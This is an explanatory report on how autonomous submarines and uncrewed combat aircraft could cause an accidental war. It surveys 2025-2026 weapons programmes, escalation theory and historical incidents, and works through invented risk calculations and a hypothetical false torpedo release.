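# Accidental War Risk from Autonomous Submarines and Strike Aircraft

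## Autonomous submarines and strike aircraft in 2026

An autonomous submarine is an uncrewed underwater vehicle, armed or unarmed, that navigates and carries out its mission without continuous human control. An autonomous strike aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that can carry out some or all of an attack in the same way. Several countries fired weapons from uncrewed submarines and combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026, nearly always in tests. Such a machine might attack something its owner did not want attacked, and the mistake might grow into a war that neither government had chosen.

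In one hypothetical accident, an uncrewed submarine is patrolling a strait that two countries claim. It has not exchanged messages with headquarters for eleven hours. Its sonar picks up propeller noise, which its software compares with stored recordings and classifies as a hostile submarine closing to attack. Before the patrol, commanders loaded conditions for firing, including the type of contact, its distance and the limits of the patrol area. The software registers every condition as met, and the vehicle launches a torpedo that sinks a survey ship. Officers at headquarters learn of the sinking from the other country's foreign ministry and have to explain that nobody ordered it.

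Nobody has publicly reported an incident like this one. Two terms help in judging how close we are to one. The commanders loaded a list of release conditions, which software checks and which must all be met before the craft may fire. Release authority is the right to order a weapon fired. A person can hold it or delegate it to a machine in advance, as the commanders did.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

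A person elsewhere controls a remotely piloted craft over a communications link. In 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre British experimental submarine, while it was submerged on the other side of the world, as the Royal Navy (2025) reported. A remote operator may steer the craft continuously, or may only send a new course or depth and wait for the craft to comply.

Automated equipment follows a fixed rule. The influence mine, an old example, lies on the seabed and detonates when the magnetic field, noise or water pressure of a passing ship crosses a preset threshold. It does not form or revise a plan, and the same signal always produces the same result.

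A vehicle operates autonomously when its software receives a goal and works out the steps, changing them as circumstances change. Australia's Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine intended for long voyages, is an example. Far out at sea, a vehicle has to handle currents, shipping and equipment faults, and it often cannot get instructions from an operator.

One craft may cross an ocean autonomously, take orders from an operator on arrival, and then lay mines that are purely automated. Autonomy in navigation therefore does not imply autonomy in firing. A submarine that finds its own way to an enemy harbour may still need a human order before it can launch a weapon, while a mine, which cannot navigate, detonates without one. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon by whether it selects and engages targets itself, and the word "autonomous" in a manufacturer's press release is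 not evidence that anyone has delegated the authority to release weapons.

### Uncrewed submarines

Ukraine has gone furthest in actual use. In December 2025 it attacked a Russian Kilo-class submarine with an underwater version of its Sea Baby drone. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) called the submarine the first casualty of the undersea drone age, though Russia denied that the attack did any damage. The submarine was in harbour, so people could pick the target before the drone set out. This is a much easier problem than in the invented strait, where the machine meets an unknown contact at sea.

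On 13 September 2026, Britain's uncrewed submarine Excalibur fired a Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo, a weapon for use against ships and submarines, at a test range in Scotland. Excalibur was delivered in January 2026 and remains an experimental vessel. *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (Naval Today, 2026) reports that neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before. (AUKUS is the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.) The British government described the test as a live firing, but *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026), citing the US Navy's account, reports that the weapon was an exercise torpedo. The engineers' stated aim was to prove the mechanical, electrical and software connections between torpedo and vehicle, and did not include finding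 or classifying a target. The follow-on programme, Project Cutlass, will use the Dive-XL, a vehicle from the American defence company Anduril, and will address tactics and command-and-control arrangements, on which release authority depends.

Ghost Shark is closer to service. Anduril developed it with Australian government scientists, and Australia is spending about A$1.7 billion on a fleet. In October 2026 the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, disclosed its payloads, which eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026) lists as up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones that can form swarms for reconnaissance and strike. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video released that month, which shows a 12-tube drone launcher and two extendable masts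 in use.

The fleet's readiness is less clear. In a statement carried by Naval Today's *Australia unveils new payloads for Ghost Shark and Speartooth UUVs* (2026), Conroy said vehicles were "rolling off the line at an increasing rate" and into the navy's hands. The anonymous newsletter Ghost Fleet Journal was more cautious in *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (2026). Citing Defense News, it reported that the navy received the first vehicle in early 2026 for testing and acceptance, and it argued that announcing a payload does not show that the payload works repeatedly in service. It seems that Australia has taken delivery of Ghost Sharks and shown one launching drones, but has not publicly shown one attacking anything.

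Its two kinds of weapon also raise different questions about authority. If the masts carry radio aerials, which seems likely, a person could approve a drone strike while the submarine waits near the surface. An ordinary mine detonates without anyone's approval. The human decision is the order to lay it, perhaps weeks before a ship passes over it.

The United States has worked on large uncrewed submarines for longer but has produced less. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that Boeing's Orca, which the navy wanted chiefly for laying mines, was about five years late. In March 2026 Anduril announced that the Pentagon had also chosen it to build an extra-large vehicle under the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform project. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that the country at present "has no major operational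 program for large-scale UUVs" (uncrewed underwater vehicles), but that this could change quickly.

China's position is the hardest to assess. It showed two extra-large models, the HSU100 and the AJX002, at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Jones said that China has shown vehicles for carrying torpedoes, special forces and supplies, but that outsiders cannot tell whether these are operational or "a form of misdirection". Shipbuilding is better evidence of intent than a parade, because a navy is unlikely to pay for large support ships to maintain a bluff. In September 2026, Sutton (2026) identified a vessel at a Chinese shipyard as probably the world's first mothership designed to deploy uncrewed submarines, part of a programme that China has never declared (*China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership*). Rogoway (2026) reported that a smaller version, built by Guangzhou Shipyard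 International, appeared a month later (*Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges*).

Leaving aside nuclear-armed craft such as Russia's Poseidon, one country has used an uncrewed submarine in an attack, two have jointly test-fired a torpedo from one, and Australia is taking delivery of a fleet that can carry weapons. Public accounts of these vehicles include their lengths, payloads and prices, but rarely who would authorise a shot. Readers therefore usually cannot tell whether a human must order every shot or whether the vehicle would be allowed to fire on its own when it is out of contact.

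### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Testing has moved faster in the air. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first phase includes two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. The Fury's first missile shot, which came to light in July 2026, opened the programme's live-fire testing with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile fired over the Mojave Desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). The Vengeance fired the same type of missile in late November, at a digital target rather than a real aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

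The Vengeance fired from an internal weapons bay, which lets it carry missiles without enlarging its radar signature. The Fury has no such bay and carries its weapons under the wings. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported that both types are on order and that the air force wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Both have been tested and are in production, but they are not yet a fielded force. All the published firings have been of air-to-air missiles. Engineers have checked how air-to-ground munitions fit on the Fury, an early step that comes well before a test drop.

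The Americans have disclosed slightly more about who authorises firing from aircraft than from submarines. The air force said that earlier flights with inert weapons were partly for "ensuring operator commands were executed precisely by the platform", so a person was giving the commands in those tests. A fighter pilot has also controlled a Fury from the cockpit of an F-22. These disclosures don't establish what the software is allowed to do in combat if the pilot is busy, dead or out of radio contact. Software can already handle much of what comes before a shot. Rogoway's site, TWZ, has reported that the X-62A, an American experimental jet, used its AI to intercept a T-38 trainer acting as an enemy aircraft.

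Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from comparable aircraft. Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, which is harder than firing at a simulated target, and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has fired an AIM-120. As with the submarines, public information about these tests shows little about how either country would divide the decision to fire between operator and machine in a war.

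China showed several uncrewed combat aircraft at the same September 2025 parade as its submarines. In November 2026 its navy announced that the *Sichuan*, a 40,000-ton amphibious assault ship, had launched and recovered a stealthy drone for the first time, as O'Connor reported. That flight is better evidence of a working aircraft than a parade display, but the announcement did not cover the drone's weapons or the rules for using them.

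Russia's nearest equivalent is the S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy stealth drone made by Sukhoi that first flew in 2019. It has come closer to combat than most of its rivals. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently because its operators had lost control of it, and Ukrainians found the remains of a glide bomb in the wreckage. Russia had only a handful of prototypes at the time. It is not publicly known how much of an attack the Okhotnik can carry out by itself.

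### Why militaries want them

A submarine without a crew needs no air, food or bunks, and can stay out for as long as its energy and machinery last. Navies never have enough crewed submarines to watch all the waters that interest them. In *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K.*, Trevithick (2026) concludes from the Excalibur trial that armed uncrewed submarines could help fill the gaps. Their small size also makes them easy to hide and move. Conroy said that an adversary will now have to consider that any shipping container on an Australian wharf might hold a Ghost Shark.

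Range is a less certain advantage than advertised. Jones pointed out that crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses much of a vehicle's space, energy and computing power. China's motherships seem to be one solution, since they could carry the vehicles most of the way.

Autonomous craft are easier to justify on cost. Australia's whole Ghost Shark contract comes to about US$1.3 billion. In October 2026 Anduril won a US Navy contract worth more than twice as much, $2.9 billion, just to build components for crewed Virginia-class submarines. A Ghost Shark cannot do what a Virginia does, so it is not necessarily the better buy, but a navy might accept losing one because it is cheaper. Autonomous craft also keep crews out of danger. Conroy said the new payloads would "do things we don't want humans to do", and the American jets are meant for the most dangerous part of an air battle. A commander who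 has no crew to lose may also send a craft into waters or airspace that a crewed one would avoid.

An enemy can jam the radio link to an aircraft. Communicating with an underwater vehicle is difficult even in peacetime, because seawater absorbs most radio signals. Jones described "basic problems of physics" that limit how far and how much anyone can communicate with such a vehicle. Frequent messages can also reveal the vehicle's position. A craft that depends on constant instructions is therefore of little use in the places where militaries most want to send it.

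These arguments support different degrees of autonomy. Endurance, cost and crew safety are reasons to remove the crew, but a navy could gain all three benefits and still have people make every decision to fire. Only the unreliable communications link is a reason to let software make that decision, and it applies most strongly to submarines. The link also causes much of the danger, because when it fails, commanders cannot send the vehicle a correction.

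### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around such machines. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with some of the powers of a separate military service. The Pentagon has sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

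The command does not exist yet, but a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* sets the timetable. Officials are to confer with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority in law. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not act.

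The approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. This is mainly a plan to buy and field craft quickly. It does not by itself change who may order them to fire, but it would put many more of them at sea and in the air while that question is still open for most types now in testing.

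## What counts as an accidental war

Suppose the survey ship in the invented strait sinks and the two countries are at war a week later. The torpedo launch was a mistake, but one government then chose to retaliate and the other to fight back. Scholars disagree about whether a war that involves so many choices can be an accident, partly because they disagree about history and partly because they use the same words in different senses.

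### Three kinds of escalation

Forrest Morgan and colleagues set out a widely used scheme in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by RAND, an American research organisation. They define escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides may have different ones. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to attack an air-defence site in Bosnia purely because the missiles suited the task, but Serb leaders saw the first use of Tomahawks in that conflict as a major escalation.

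In deliberate escalation, a government crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, because it hopes to gain something or wants to send a message. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy.

In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately without realizing that the act crosses a line that matters to the other side. The Tomahawks are a small example and the Korean War is a large one. In 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army back and advanced into the North. Officials in Washington considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility, but China did intervene, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu, the river on China's border, had provoked the intervention, but Chinese records suggest that the line that mattered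 to China was the 38th parallel, much farther south.

The political scientist Barry Posen wrote the best-known study of the problem, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which is mainly about conventional attacks that weaken an enemy's nuclear forces as a side effect. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) lists the three causes Posen identified: defensive preparations that frighten another state (the "security dilemma"), commanders' confused and incomplete information (the "fog of war"), and military doctrine that favours attack.

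In accidental escalation, the government did not intend the act at all. A crew may bomb the wrong place because of a navigation error, or mistake one target for another. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by accident. The British bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. The two countries were already at war, so the accident affected only how they fought.

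RAND also counts cases in which troops misunderstand or ignore their government's wishes, and cases in which leaders set unsuitable rules for their forces. Unsuitable rules matter a good deal for uncrewed craft. Commanders might load a badly written list of conditions for releasing weapons. Even if the software applied it perfectly, the craft could fire at something its owner did not want attacked, which is called a false release.

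The remedies also differ. Threats can deter a government that is weighing whether to escalate, but they cannot stop sonar software from misidentifying the sound of a propeller. To prevent inadvertent escalation, each side has to learn the other's thresholds, which governments are reluctant to explain because they may reveal a weakness. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and firm control of forces. These remedies can conflict, because forces kept ready to fire to deter an attack have more opportunities to fire by mistake.

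One crisis can include all three kinds. In the strait, an accident would lead to deliberate retaliation by a government that misunderstood what had happened. A usable definition therefore has to depend on how the war starts. An accidental war is sustained fighting between states that begins with an unintended act and that neither government had chosen beforehand. It still counts as accidental if governments make deliberate choices after that act.

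### Dogger Bank, 1904

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan, and its Baltic Fleet was crossing the North Sea on the way to the Pacific. The officers had heard rumours that Japanese torpedo boats were lying in wait, and one of their ships had reported by radio that torpedo boats were attacking it. There were no torpedo boats, but on the night of 21 October the fleet came upon trawlers from the English port of Hull near the Dogger Bank and opened fire. The Russians sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and hit their own cruiser *Aurora*.

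This was a false release by human crews. Britain was Japan's ally, the British public was furious, and Royal Navy cruisers shadowed the Russian fleet as far as Spain. But the Russian government expressed regret, left several officers behind to give evidence, and agreed to an international inquiry. The commission met in Paris and found that the Russians had no justification for firing. Russia paid compensation, and Britain and Russia did not go to war.

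Several things helped prevent war. Russia had no reason to want a second enemy, so the British could believe it had made a mistake. The two governments had days to exchange messages, and the inquiry had witnesses to question. An uncrewed submarine would have no officers to leave behind as witnesses. Its owner might offer the vehicle's data logs instead, but the other side would have to trust that they were complete and genuine.

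### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of a war that leaders lost control of. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which triggered it, and Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia a month later were both deliberate. The argument about loss of control concerns what happened next. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's war plan called for defeating France before turning on Russia, and the quickest way into France was through Belgium.

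German officers had worked out the railway timetables long before. The plan required troops to cross the Belgian border almost at once and seize the railway junction at Liège. Britain had a treaty commitment to defend Belgium, and keeping Britain out of the war was a central aim of German diplomacy. RAND treats the mobilisation order as inadvertent escalation because the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could have learned what it involved only from the army. On 1 August the Kaiser asked whether the army could march east only, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it could not. As with a list of release conditions, people had settled the response in advance, and their leaders found it very hard to change during the crisis.

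The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed this account in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He argued that political leaders understood that mobilisation meant war, and that the Russians ordered it because they had concluded that war was coming anyway. An essay in The New York Review of Books took a middle position, arguing that each power expected the other side to yield, as one side usually had in earlier crises. Historians have argued about this for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived.

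Whoever is right, the war of 1914 was not accidental as defined above, because it began with intended acts and Austria-Hungary's government wanted to fight Serbia. It is better evidence of how rigid plans can affect a crisis that has already begun.

### The case against accidental wars

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth for *The Causes of War* and concluded that "no wars are unintended or 'accidental'". He wrote that leaders do not intend the length of the war, the bloodshed or the defeat. He kept that conclusion in the fourth edition (2025), which Lehmann reviewed in *The Paradoxes of War*. Evan Luard, a British scholar and politician, reached much the same conclusion in *War in International Society* (1986), where he could find no war since 1400 in which neither side intended to fight when it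 broke out.

In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply Blainey's argument to the United States and China. They argue that an accident can give a government a pretext for war but cannot cause one. Leaders go to war when they expect gains that peace cannot bring, and usually when they expect the war to be short. In 1999 an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. People died in both incidents, but neither created a serious risk of war.

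Governments have held back even when the killing was deliberate. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and Washington did not retaliate. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, but it did not lead to war between the United States and Iran at the time. Governments that can tolerate such losses ought to find it easier to tolerate a mistake.

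The sceptics are also right that waging a war requires governments to move forces, issue orders and keep fighting while diplomats offer them ways out. A government that does not want a war therefore has many chances to stop.

Luard's test would count almost any war that begins with retaliation as intentional, because at least one side will have intended to fight by the time war broke out, even if an accident persuaded it to. Pottinger and Turpin go further and claim that the decision for war would not depend on the accident. That seems too strong for a leader who is undecided, since an accident could change what the leader believes about the enemy or make restraint look like weakness. The United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1964 partly in response to a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never took place. Historians can call that report a pretext or a cause, and the sequence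 of events alone is not enough to determine which it was.

### Why accidents keep happening

The main reply to the sceptics comes from people who study accidents. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after investigating the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He focused on systems whose parts interact in complex ways, so that small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for operators to intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning rare but bound to happen eventually. Extra safety devices help only up to a point, because each adds another part that can fail or confuse the operators.

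The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The organisation in charge of those weapons should have been among the most able to avoid serious accidents, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, retell one from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the air force rushed Minuteman missiles onto alert. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew was physically able to launch them without authorisation. Bennett, in a chapter published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, counts thirteen close calls involving accidental or unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon.

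An armed autonomous submarine fits Perrow's description quite well. Its sonar, navigation, classification software and release conditions all affect one another, and the launch may follow within seconds of the last condition being met. His theory is a good reason to expect a false release sooner or later. It is a much weaker reason to expect a war, and none of the accidents Sagan described led to one. Perrow and Sagan explain why a weapon might be released by mistake, and Blainey and Luard explain why governments might not go to war over it. The risk of accidental war depends on both the chance of a mistaken release and how governments respond to it.

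### From an encounter to a war

The argument for the danger is a chain of steps. An uncrewed craft meets a possible target and fires when its owner would not have wanted it to. The weapon kills people. Their government believes the attack was deliberate and retaliates before it receives an explanation it accepts. The fighting spreads into a war.

All the figures in this table are invented. They show how the arithmetic works and do not estimate the real risk.

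| Step | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a false release per encounter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that it causes lethal harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the other side reads the harm as deliberate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of retaliation before an explanation | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the fighting spreads to war | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| **Chance of war per year** | **about 0.15%** | **about 5%** |

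Ten thousand encounters a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, produce one false release a year on average. Multiplying the remaining factors in the calm column gives an annual risk of war of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. The crisis column gives 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0486, or about 4.9% a year, so a crisis lasting one month would carry a risk of about 0.4%. A false release is roughly 32 times as likely to end in war during the crisis as in calm conditions, although the machine is no less accurate.

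A sceptic would object mainly to the last step. If the chance of spread in calm conditions were 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 20, the annual risk would fall to 0.003%. A hypothetical scenario in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, which Barrett wrote for RAND, gives some support for a low value. A Norwegian naval vessel hits a Russian one in Arctic fog, and Russian leaders eventually believe that they have grounds to use nuclear weapons. The scenario reaches that point only after warning shots, a decision to fire on ships, reinforcements from several countries and the unrelated collapse of Ukraine's government. Most of the steps that turn the collision into a war are human decisions.

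HCSS's *Back to the Brink* argues that escalation, whatever its cause, easily reinforces itself because avoiding defeat becomes a goal in itself. If so, an incident is unlikely to spread before anyone retaliates, but the chance rises quickly afterwards.

### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer only if each is the probability of that step given all the earlier ones. The same background conditions affect several steps. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* calls such conditions "accelerants". For example, a government that already expects an attack is more likely to see a sinking as deliberate, to retaliate quickly and to keep fighting.

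Using average probabilities for the whole year can understate the risk of accidental war. With the invented values in the table, a year with eleven calm months and one month of crisis has a risk of about 0.54% if the two periods are calculated separately and added. Three quarters of that risk comes from the month of crisis. Averaging each probability over the year before multiplying gives only about 0.26%.

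Even that calculation assumes the craft themselves operate as usual. In a crisis, a navy would probably send more of them to the disputed area, and commanders might loosen the release conditions. If encounters and the false-release rate both tripled for that month, the year's risk would reach about 3.8%. Craft of the same type also run the same software, so a single flaw could produce several false releases in one week. A government might accept one torpedo as a mistake, but would be less likely to accept that explanation for several.

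Nuclear warning systems are one example of the standard of proof dropping in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the procedures at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. In normal times, officers wanted signs of an attack from both satellites and radar before they reported high confidence that one was under way. In a crisis, one kind of sensor was enough, and they could treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

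Dependence can also reduce the risk. Lin-Greenberg notes that leaders often show restraint when the stakes are high, as the Americans did over Cuba. A frightened government might retaliate faster or check more carefully. The invented crisis column is based on the assumption that it retaliates faster.

### Published estimates

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. They call this "inadvertent" war. Their usage differs from RAND's because the leaders would knowingly order an attack, based on a false report.

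Their model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an outcome. It multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough. If the resulting rate is *r* per year, the chance of at least one war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). For small rates this is almost the same as *r* × *t*, which is accurate enough for the table above.

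The model gives a mean risk of about 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. About half of the risk in the main version comes from crises, though the model's inputs imply that the two countries would be in crisis less than 0.2% of the time.

The ranges are wide because the most important input, the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false alarm, is almost unknown. Barrett and colleagues say in their appendix that they found no applicable case during a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm periods they had one case, from 1995, when Russian warning systems detected a Norwegian research rocket and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Checking the results against history did not narrow them much, because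 37 years without such a war rule out, at the 95% level, only yearly risks above about 8%.

Kempkey and colleagues face a similar problem in estimating how often smaller wars grow into wars between great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers become involved on opposing sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that attempts to de-escalate fail. The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, and none became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this record reflects successful management of a continuously high risk. The superpowers had channels for talking to each other and hours to decide, and AI could shorten that time.

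That may be right, but a record of no accidental wars is as consistent with low pressure as with good management. The authors' evidence of pressure is 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Barrett and colleagues list 999 alarms for the first seven of those years, apparently from the same records, and place them at the lowest of three levels. No more than two alarms a year reached the middle level, and no American alarm is known to have reached the top level, where the president decides whether to launch. Most of the 1,152 were therefore a long way from causing a war.

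The sceptics' record of accidents that did not lead to war has the same limitation. In the invented chain, an accident that kills people has a 0.5% chance of leading to war in calm conditions and a 16% chance in a crisis. Twenty lethal accidents without a war would rule out only chances above about 14%. They would test the crisis figure only if all twenty had happened during crises, and neither the Belgrade bombing nor the EP-3 collision did.

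Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023) includes researcher Oliver Guest's personal guess at how much autonomous weapons add to the risk of nuclear war. He thought that four effects of AI together made nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely, and he attributed about 5% of that increase to conventionally armed autonomous weapons. On his figures, such weapons would raise a 10% chance of nuclear war to about 10.15%. Guest doubted that a clash between machines would spread quickly to nuclear forces, because battlefield communications are poor. But poor communications would also delay the owner's explanation, and his estimate excludes wars that stay conventional.

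Models like these are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting wars. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year when both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders longer to judge an alarm. In the invented chain, halving the chance of hasty retaliation cuts the risk as much as making the software twice as accurate. Pottinger and Turpin would expect little from a hotline, since China has suspended military contacts with the United States several times. A navy can measure its software's accuracy in trials, but none is known to have published a false-release rate for an armed uncrewed submarine.

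## How software decides that a weapon may be fired

The submarine in the strait sank a survey ship because its software registered every release condition as met. A release condition is a true-or-false test on a value held in the craft's memory, such as its estimated position or the time since its last message. The software joins the tests with "and", so the craft has permission to fire only when all of them are true. The submarine in the strait also held release authority, so it fired once it had permission.

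A target list is simpler. It names what forces may attack, either a particular ship or a class of ships, and leaves open when, where and on what evidence. Rules of engagement are directions from a government or a senior commander about when forces may use force. Governments and commanders write them for people and use terms such as "hostile intent", meaning a judged threat of imminent attack. Sonar cannot measure intent, so an engineer who wants software to apply such a rule has to substitute something that a sensor can register, perhaps a contact that turns towards the submarine and closes at more than eight knots. A captain would treat that movement only as a clue, and might remember that fishing boats also move this way.

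A human order to fire authorizes one attack at one moment, and the person who gave it can usually cancel it until launch. Commanders who load release conditions approve attacks in advance, on contacts that nobody has detected yet.

### One contact and eight conditions

Navies keep their real lists secret. This one belongs to the imaginary submarine, and all its settings are invented.

| Condition | Setting | Source of the value | If the value is missing |
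|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Contact at least 2 km inside the patrol area | Vehicle's estimated position, plus sonar | Hold fire |
| Time window | First 72 hours of the patrol | Onboard clock | Hold fire |
| Contact class | Hostile submarine | Sonar classifier | Hold fire |
| Confidence | Score of 0.90 or more for five minutes | Sonar classifier | Hold fire |
| Distance | 2 to 8 km | Sonar | Hold fire |
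| Protected vessels | None within 5 km of the contact | Other sonar contacts | Assume there are none |
| Alert level | Orange or higher | Last message from headquarters | Keep the last value |
| Age of last order | Under 24 hours | Clock and message log | Hold fire |

Eleven hours before the sinking, the vehicle raises a mast, fixes its position by satellite, receives a message that sets the alert level to orange, and then dives. At 02:10, in the 31st hour of the patrol, its sonar picks up propeller noise.

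The software places the contact 3.5 km inside the patrol area. Its estimate of the vehicle's position has drifted by about a kilometre since the satellite fix, but the 2 km margin allows for that. The software correctly evaluates the area and time conditions as true.

The classifier compares the noise with its stored recordings and gives "hostile submarine" a score of 0.93. The contact is a survey ship slowly towing instruments on quiet electric motors, and the recordings contained almost nothing like it. At 02:13 the score dips to 0.87 and the five-minute count restarts, finishing at 02:18. The sonar estimates the distance at 6 km, which is also within limits.

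Next the software checks every other contact within 5 km of this one for protected vessels, meaning civilian and other ships that it must not attack. It finds none. The survey ship is a protected vessel, but the software has already labelled it a submarine, so it doesn't count it.

The remaining values come from headquarters. Officers there lowered the alert level to yellow five hours earlier, after the two foreign ministers spoke, but the vehicle was too deep to receive the message, so the software still uses orange. The last order is eleven hours old, well under the limit. All eight conditions are true, and the vehicle launches its torpedo. No component has broken down, and an inspector who later reads the log will find that the software applied the list exactly as the commanders loaded it.

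### Where the judgement went

The log would show eight results in the same format, although some rest on much better evidence than others. The clock is accurate, but the position is an estimate that gets worse between satellite fixes. The vehicle doesn't sense the alert level, so the software treats the last message it received as current.

Three of the eight conditions (contact class, confidence and protected vessels) depend on the same classifier, so the list does not provide eight independent safeguards. Suppose the classifier confidently mistakes a harmless ship for a hostile submarine once in 1,000 encounters. If a separate sensor checked for protected vessels and missed one in 100, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, both checks would fail together once in 100,000 encounters. In the imaginary submarine, the second check fails whenever the first one does, so the rate stays at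 one in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher.

The 0.90 threshold also depends on a judgement about how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the score is the true probability *p* that the contact is hostile. Let *F* be the harm from sinking a harmless ship and *M* the harm from letting a hostile submarine go. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from firing and *p* × *M* from holding fire, so firing is better only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). A threshold of 0.90 therefore implies that a mistaken sinking is nine times as bad as a missed submarine. Someone who thought it 999 times as bad, because it might start a war, would need a threshold of 0.999. In calm conditions, a foreign submarine that gets away does its rival very little harm, so the threshold should be so close to 1 that the vehicle would almost never fire.

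That ratio is a political judgement that a government might expect to make. In practice, an engineer may pick 0.90 because it gave good results in trials, and a staff officer may copy it from the previous patrol, without either having to consider how a mistaken sinking would harm the country.

### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Designers also have to decide what the system does when a value is missing. A fail-safe system holds fire when it lacks information or contact. Train brakes are fail-safe because air pressure holds them off, so a burst hose stops the train. A fail-deadly system moves towards firing in the same circumstances. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to send nuclear launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, was partly fail-deadly. Lost contact with the leaders was one of the signs that could activate it, although by most accounts officers in a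 bunker still had to act.

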